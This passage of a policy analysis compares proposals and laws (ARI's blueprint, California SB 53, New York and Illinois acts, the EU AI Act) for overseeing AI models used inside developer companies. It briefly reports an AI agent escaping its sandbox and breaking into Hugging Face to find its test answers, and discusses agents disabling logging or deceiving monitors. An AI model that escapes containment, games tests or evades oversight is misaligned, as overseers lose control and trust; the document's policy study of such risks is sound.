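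Security at this level would probably cost more than any of the other duties. Acharya and Delaney suggest that the US government provide intelligence support to help defend the industry. This seems reasonable, since a company on its own has little hope of matching a foreign intelligence service.

### A responsible officer and board

Companies can give up safeguards without anyone quite deciding to. For example, a team under deadline pressure might skip a test, another team might assume it was done, and the board might never hear about it. To prevent this, ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to oversee internal deployment.

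An older proposal, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), argues that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should set up an internal audit team, as companies in other industries do. Such a team checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board, independently of senior management. At Alder, the officer might approve new models for internal use, and the auditors would check a sample of those approvals and tell the directors about any that lacked the required tests.

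A company of Alder's size could easily afford the salaries. The main drawback is slower decisions, since an officer who has to sign for a model will want time to read the evidence. How much the signature matters depends on what happens if it is wrong. ARI's blueprint describes penalties for a developer that makes knowingly false statements or fails to keep required records, but a legislature would have to decide whether the officer should also face personal penalties.

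### Telling the government

Officials have little chance of dealing with a dangerous internal model if they don't know it exists. Stix and colleagues would have companies submit system cards for internal models to the government, similar to those that developers publish for released models. Acharya and Delaney want more government evaluations of internal systems.

ARI's plan would require AI developers to file regular confidential reports on automated AI R&D and to report safety incidents promptly. It would also give whistleblowers legal protection. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the plan in October, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

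The recent incidents have strengthened the case for mandatory reports. OpenAI told the public and European regulators about the escape in July, but a company with more to hide might not report one. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Both kinds of inquiry would depend on companies having kept good logs.

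ARI would also let designated senior officials halt a model's development, internal deployment or release in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. For a model kept in-house, much of that evidence would have to come from the company's own filings and records.

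Sharing information creates a security risk as well as work for the company's staff. ARI would keep the filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. But a foreign intelligence service that couldn't get into Alder might try the regulator instead, so the government would have to protect the filings about as well as Alder protects its own secrets.

### Which duties depend on good safety tests

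| Duty | Records that would show compliance | What depends on reliable safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before use | Dated test results and a signed decision to proceed | Nearly everything |
| Access limits | Permission lists, approvals and exceptions | How much access a particular model can safely have |
| Logging and monitoring | Complete logs, alerts and what staff did about them | Whether the monitoring catches misbehaviour |
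| Protection of weights and secrets | Access records, vetting files and results of staged break-ins | Very little, since ordinary security testing does most of the work |
| Officer and board | Appointments, signed decisions, minutes and audit reports | Whether the safety claims that the officer signs are true |
| Sharing information | Filings and incident reports that match internal records | How much the reported test results are worth |

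Most of the duties have one part that works without good safety tests and another that depends on them. For instance, a law could already require Alder to keep a complete log, but nobody could yet guarantee that the system reading the log would detect a deceptive agent.

A company can partly make up for poor tests with tighter permissions. If Alder can't tell whether its new model is trustworthy, it can deny the model access to the training cluster and require people to approve its code. These restrictions get more expensive as the model takes over more of the research. Alder would then have a commercial reason to develop better tests, because convincing evidence of safety would let it loosen the restrictions.

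The company would also have a reason to accept weak evidence, which is the best argument for having an outsider judge whether the tests are good enough. ARI would give that job to the government and not allow it to be delegated.

### The paperwork objection

Suppose Alder appoints a safety officer whom nobody listens to, writes an access policy but grants an exception to every team that asks, and stores logs that nobody reads. Its records would be complete, but its models would be hardly any safer.

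The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation can "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and let business continue as usual. It is particularly worried about a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. Laws in California and New York give its warning about weak regulation some support. They require large developers to publish frameworks that address internal use, but Maheshwari and colleagues find that the laws leave companies "significant discretion" over what to put in their risk reports.

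ARI agrees that a published framework isn't enough, so it proposes two government teams. One would test the models, and the other, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine the company's practices. The testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, while the examiners could find that the company had never run its evaluations. Companies would not face penalties for mistakes they corrected in good faith, or merely for telling the truth. Complying with the federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

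This is a good reply where an examiner can check a document against something else. She can log in with an agent's account and try to open a forbidden file, pick fifty alerts and ask what happened to each, or compare the date of a risk assessment with the model's first use in the logs. The reply is weaker for boards, because minutes can show that directors received a warning but not that they took it seriously. It is also weaker for the quality of risk assessments, because an examiner can confirm that Alder ran its tests without knowing whether they measure the right thing.

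Examiners are also scarce. ARI expects the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't continuously examine every developer as the industry grows. It would eventually let accredited private firms do part of the work, with developers paying them through a fund the regulator controls. But ARI says no healthy market of such firms exists yet, so government staff would have to do all the work at first, and Congress would have to pay for enough of them.

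## The case for starting with mandatory disclosure: California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not created the resident examiners that ARI wants, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted much lighter requirements. Their laws let large developers design their own safety practices, but require them to publish those practices, follow them and send confidential reports to a state office. Supporters argue that officials don't yet know enough to write good safety rules, and that compulsory disclosure is a way to learn. They mostly don't claim that the laws make internal use safe.

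### Learning before prescribing

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes that companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped the California law, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach.

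A detailed rule could become outdated. A legislature that prescribed safety tests in 2023 would probably have written them for chatbots that answer questions, but by 2026 the main concern inside companies was agents that work for hours with access to private code. A duty to explain how the company manages the risks of internal use applies equally well to both.

John Bailey similarly argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that states should begin with compulsory transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal for entity-based regulation, is more pessimistic about the present. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he writes that people mostly "rely on faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well. He lists missing safeguards, including security rules for the labs and a requirement to test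 AI systems that other AI systems engineered. Yet he opposes imposing such standards now, because he doubts that policymakers could design them.

This argument depends on having enough time to learn. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without human work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect this as early as summer 2027. If they are right, a state that spends two years collecting reports before writing any rules will write them too late.

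### Whom California's law covers

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates, so a company can't escape the revenue test by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

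Revenue is a strange test for internal use, though. Alder, the hypothetical developer that spends $6 billion a year and releases nothing, might have no revenue. If investors fund it and it has no high-revenue affiliate, Alder counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state any account of its internal use.

Alder would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the state couldn't use it to fine Alder for hiding an incident. This gap matters little for now because the best-known developers sell their models, but it would matter for a company that followed Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A test based on research spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's,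 would close the gap.

The framework and the reports on internal use have another gap, which applies even to a company with plenty of revenue. They cover only "frontier models", meaning models above the compute threshold, so they would leave out a successor like Alder's, which is stronger but took less compute to train.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which companies and models the act covers. The Department cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

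### What the law requires for internal use

Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. But SB 53 has separate provisions for internal use, which the federal bill's ban lacks.

These provisions rest on a broad definition of where risk can arise. A "catastrophic risk" can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition is narrower about the harm itself. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

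- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Automated AI R&D is not on this list. A company could use its models to do most of its research and still conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it had no catastrophic risk to assess. The company would have to consider the automation only as a possible cause of one of the listed harms, such as losing control of a model.

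Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. One is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company would therefore need to explain how it handles the risk that, say, a coding agent switches off the software that records its actions. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the review of risk assessments before the company releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", which the act does not define. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

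The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The act does not list what a summary should contain, so the content will depend on how thorough the assessments are that the company has committed itself to, and a company with a thin framework may have very little to send.

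Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office, and the reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. In the July 2026 escape at OpenAI, the agent broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to its test, according to a hearing paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That escape may not count as an incident, because it apparently hurt nobody and was far below the scale of a catastrophe.

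The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agent broke out of its sandbox without deceiving anyone, though a regulator could reply that getting out unnoticed is a kind of deception. California's law may therefore not have required anyone to report the best-known internal incident of the year.

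This was partly a choice. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis of the bill, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with the confidential summaries.

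Confidentiality is reasonable because a frank account of how a model might get past a company's monitoring would interest a thief. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the earlier version. A company with Alder's budget spends that much in about ninety minutes, so any deterrent effect would have to come mostly from the publicity of a lawsuit.

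### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts her objection that the text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed on changes with the legislature before signing the Act, and she signed those changes in March 2026. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

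The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions and all ten framework topics. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026 and does the same. The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, registration and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
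| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the state agency agrees to |
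| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

New York's registration duty applies before release. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of supervision. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

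The charge for supervision probably matters more than that fine, because it can pay for staff at the new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could try to specify, without waiting for the legislature, what an internal-use summary must contain. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power over the summaries.

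New York's act has a territorial limit that matters more for internal models than for released ones. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". A public chatbot meets this test once New Yorkers use it, but Alder's in-house model would not meet it if all of Alder's researchers and servers were in California. The act would probably cover the model if Alder opened a Manhattan office where engineers used it.

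The Illinois law is the first of the three to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year from 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site.

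The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is a real improvement for internal use, since someone from outside will compare the company's written practices with what it does. But the auditor only checks compliance, and the company still decides most of the practices.

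The Illinois act's drafters don't seem to have thought much about a company that releases nothing. The company must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", but the act, like California's, uses "deploy" only for access by third parties. It isn't clear how long the company must keep the report if it only uses the model internally.

Levi and colleagues describe the three laws as an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The second description fits the rules on internal use better, because the laws word the framework duties almost identically. A company could write one framework for all three states and adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere. It would need separate procedures mainly for filing.

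### California's first year

California has set up the reporting channel. The Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page doesn't give the number of reports or summaries received, and it mentions no enforcement action. Outsiders therefore can't use it to tell whether companies are filing on time or how long a typical summary is.

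The Office's first annual report, which the act requires from January 1, 2027, will help only a little. It must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the Office has reviewed, but it doesn't have to cover the summaries. If companies reported no incidents that met the narrow definition, the report could be nearly empty.

The public has learned more from what companies chose to publish, such as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's post on monitoring its coding agents. In November OpenAI also published evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, which Hashim and colleagues found less alarming than a recent report on Anthropic. Researchers also survey companies directly, as in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose survey included three questions on internal deployments, compared with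 sixteen on whistleblowing policies.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and these might discuss internal use. By then, however, staff may have been using the model for months.

Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report in November 2026, about a year after the law passed. They observe that risks which had been hypothetical are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. They think California's early decisions will shape its approach for years, particularly on which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports. The advice may reach the right people, since one of the writers now works at the Office of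 Emergency Services. (Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI.)

Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They say California still has to respond to recursive self-improvement, among other challenges, and define it as AI fully automating AI R&D, possibly causing an "intelligence explosion". They also want stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more complete information about serious incidents.

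### Summaries without a safety standard

The usual criticism of SB 53 is that a company can comply with it and still be reckless. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and called its approach "very light-touch". Suppose a company writes in its framework that its agents may change training code without human approval, that it considered the danger once and found it acceptable, and that it will reassess it next year. If this is true and the company does what it wrote, the Attorney General would struggle to find a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry.

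Supporters can point out that California's law makes a company's own promises binding. Before 2026, a developer could publish a safety policy and ignore it when a deadline approached. Now a large developer risks a penalty if it fails to follow its framework or makes misleading statements about it. This is worth having, but it gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of a 24-hour review before every internal launch. Public criticism of weak frameworks might lead companies to be more specific.

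The more ambitious reply is that disclosure will produce the evidence for better rules, but that evidence has to reach the people who write them. SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature and the governor, but it doesn't expressly allow them to send internal-use summaries. The documents most relevant to future rules on internal use might therefore stay with a few officials in an emergency agency.

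New York's drafters handled this better. The state's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and its yearly report, starting in 2028, can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets and security. California could copy both provisions without making any company's secrets public.

California has already begun moving towards stricter rules. In September 2026, after alarm over AI systems escaping their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, one on independent organizations that assess AI systems and one on a state registry of AI auditors.

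The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

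Supporters of disclosure hoped for roughly this sequence, with a light law followed by a stronger one. It is some evidence against the fear that weak rules make stronger ones impossible. But the governor's office justified the change by citing dozens of incidents and companies' push to have AI build new AI. It didn't cite any pattern in the confidential summaries, and the July escape became known because OpenAI disclosed it. So far, SB 53 has mainly given California definitions and an office to build on. It will be easier to judge whether the filings themselves improve the next law once the Legislature takes up the recommendations.

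### Where federal preemption stands

Congress could still override all three laws through federal preemption. A valid federal law displaces state law on the same subject when the two conflict or when Congress wants a single national rule. In late 2025, the White House tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order that, according to IAPP, relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding.

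Such an order can put pressure on a state, but it doesn't repeal the state's statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, goes further and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A court might well accept that an executive order alone can't do so. The claim about agencies is less certain, because a federal regulation can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the authority.

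The most detailed attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

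A freeze aimed at AI development would especially threaten the provisions on internal use, since they regulate what a company does while it builds its models. Whether losing those provisions would weaken oversight depends on what the federal audits cover. Two audits a year that examined internal use could easily be more useful than four confidential summaries, but audits confined to released models would leave a gap that the states couldn't fill for three years.

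Trahan has since moved towards a different approach. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. It would also add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, filling the gap in the definition that all three states use. Newsom likewise wants Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum.

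By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither a freeze nor a floor, so the three state laws stood. Even without a new federal statute, SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence agency hired a company to run an unreleased model and the contract forbade telling anyone else about it, the company could argue that it no longer had to give California a summary of the risks.

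## The case that the EU AI Act already covers models kept in-house

Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act, a product-safety law from 2024, doesn't explicitly cover internal use, but some lawyers think it applies to many in-house models anyway. Product law can apply without a sale. EU machinery rules, for instance, cover a machine that a factory builds for its own use. If the AI Act works the same way, a willing regulator could apply it to these models without a new kind of statute.

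The July 2026 escape at OpenAI made the question more pressing, because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Two months later, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the Act may cover such models and that companies cannot assume "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

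### Systems, models and the market

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, which combine a model with an interface, tools and data. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places a system on the EU market or puts one into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording.

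"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. The supply must happen "in the course of a commercial activity", but it can be free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either directly to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union".

The distinction between models and systems matters because the most relevant duties apply to models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The strictest rules for systems concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments postponed those rules. An agent that debugs training code probably isn't high-risk. Covering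 the in-house system may therefore achieve little unless the Act also covers the model.

### Four ways to reach an in-house system

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research makes the most detailed case for coverage in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Apollo Research's short summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), calls the question open but lists four readings of Article 2 that would bring in-house systems under the Act.

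The simplest argument relies on the words "for own use". A company that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding agent has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. If a company couldn't "supply" a system to itself, the words "own use" would have almost no meaning.

The Act might also apply because of who uses the model. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" located in the EU, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone using a system under its own authority. An American developer's European staff could meet this definition.

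Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose a company's AI agent in California writes a training method, and the company sends the method to engineers in Paris, who use it. The Act would cover the agent even if nobody in the EU had logged in to it. This reading fits the wording, but it would greatly extend the Act's scope, since the use of one file in the EU might be enough to bring a system under it.

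The remaining reading is that using a system in-house counts as placing it on the market. Pistillo points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context", and to the EU's deforestation law, which includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. This is the weakest of the four readings because, as Pistillo acknowledges, it strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

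### Recital 97 and the model inside the system

Supporters rely mainly on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, to argue that the Act covers the model. Under this recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

The argument then takes three steps. When a company connects its unreleased model to tools and private code, it creates an AI system. When it gives that system to staff in the EU, it puts the system into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside as placed on the market, so the Act's duties for models apply. Pistillo thinks this would cover most in-house frontier models, because a model without tools or permissions can't do much research. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, though they describe key boundaries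 as untested.

Pistillo also argues that it would be inconsistent for the Act to leave out in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, because it would still apply to in-house systems built on narrower models, which are usually less capable and less worrying. But legislators may have wanted this result. Other commentators have described the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems.

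The bigger obstacle is another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It says the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion applies even after the company has built the model into a system.

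The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count in-house use as one way of placing a model on the market, if the work is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions. Pistillo cites this in-house example as support for the broad reading of market placement but leaves out the conditions.

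The guidelines don't define "essential", so it is open to argument whether AI research is essential for providing a product. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A company that relies on AI this heavily, and sells the models it builds, would struggle to call the work inessential. It could still reply that customers would keep their current model if all research stopped.

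The rights condition is easier to apply. An in-house model that sorts job applications clearly affects people's rights, so the Act would, oddly, cover it more easily than a model that designs its own successor.

Supporters also depend on Recital 97 more than opponents do. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. If a court gave Recital 97 no weight, the exclusion for internal processes would disappear, but so would the rule that treats a built-in model as placed on the market. That would leave Article 2(1)(a), which covers general-purpose models only when somebody places them on the market.

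### The research exclusions

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates a further problem. Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying reads this exclusion together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and concludes that the duties for models presuppose a marketed model, which leaves a structural gap for unreleased ones. On this reading, OpenAI's research model might not have been a general-purpose model in the legal sense, however capable it was. Zhang expects lawmakers may eventually need a new category, the "quasi-provider", to close the gap.

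One reply is that the exclusion concerns work on the model itself. A prototype that engineers are still testing would be outside the Act, but a working model that they use to build something else would not. Recital 97 also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so an agent that also maintains the company's servers would not qualify for it. The argument is harder to make for an agent that does only AI research. Supporters would have to argue that the company had already placed its model on the market by building it into a working system.

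Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only what happens before a system is in use, such as planning experiments and at least some training, rather than all in-house work. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it says the Act applies once a company puts the resulting system into service. The argument is convincing for systems, but for models it depends on the disputed question of what counts as placing a model on the market.

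Article 2(8) also affects whether the Act covers accidents. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and the article excludes activities such as testing a model that nobody has yet put into use.

Article 2(6) can exempt systems and models already in use, but only if a company "specifically developed" them and put them into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model that a company trained for sale and also uses in research isn't exempt, because research isn't its sole purpose. Under Recital 25, the Act still applies to other systems used for research. The recital also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research.

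The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. It puts scaling up production in a separate category. By analogy, scientific AI research might include work on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Research on getting more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

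The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project but still pure science, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A new learning method may also begin as basic science and end up in the next product. Pistillo leaves open whether a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for that system.

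The words "specifically" and "sole" make Article 2(6) a poor defence for a company whose research is meant to improve the models it sells.

### Alder without and with a European office

Alder, the imaginary company that releases nothing, uses its best model to help design the next one. Suppose all its staff and servers are in California. Then suppose it opens an office in Dublin, where 50 engineers use the same model through an in-house research agent.

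| Reading | Staff only in California | The same model, with staff in Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Own use as putting into service | Not covered | Covers the agent |
| In-house use as market placement | Not covered | Might cover the agent and the model, but strains the wording |
| Deployer located in the EU | Not covered | Covers the agent |
| Output used in the EU | Covered only if somebody in the EU uses the results | Covers the agent |
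| Model built into a system (Recital 97) | Not covered | Covers the model, unless the exclusion for internal processes or research applies |

The Act doesn't apply to Alder while it stays in California and nobody in Europe uses the results. "Own use in the Union" can't be read to cover a model that only Californians use.

The Act probably covers the agent because of the Dublin office. Its coverage of the model is less certain. Alder sells nothing, so it can argue that its research isn't essential to any product or service for third parties. The case for covering the model would be much stronger if Alder sold an older model in Europe and used the new one to improve it.

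Alder could also avoid the question by blocking the Dublin engineers' access to the agent and its results. This would inconvenience them but cost far less than complying.

### Models on their way to market

The argument is easier to make for a model that a company intends to sell. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and expects the provider to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which may happen before training starts. A model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for six weeks before its limited release, would therefore be subject to these duties during those six weeks if Anthropic planned to offer it in Europe.

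Whether the company plans to sell the model matters, though. The European Commission describes notification as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", and a company with no plans to sell could argue that it isn't the model's "provider" yet.

The guidelines also treat everything a provider later develops from the same pre-training run as one model, which may prove more important than Recital 97. If a company sells a model in Europe and keeps a version without safeguards for its researchers, both versions would seem to share one lifecycle and one set of duties. By this reasoning, many in-house variants are already covered, but a model from a new pre-training run would not be if the company has not marketed any model from that run.

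### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models that the Act covers, so it can't settle whether the Act covers models kept in-house. For covered models, it goes further than the American state laws. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

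Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and a change in the model's tools or inference compute can trigger a new assessment. Measure 4.2 lets a company continue developing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. In principle, this would stop a company from giving a dangerous model to its own researchers. But Kwon and Casper point out that signatories define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and might classify internal use as low-risk.

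The Code also requires a Model Report for each model. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools, but the company largely decides which changes are material.

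These reports would be very useful for supervising automated research, but a company has to write one only if it places the model on the market. For purely in-house systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the Recital 97 argument. If giving an agent to staff in Dublin counts as placing the model inside it on the market, the company should have to write a full report then too.

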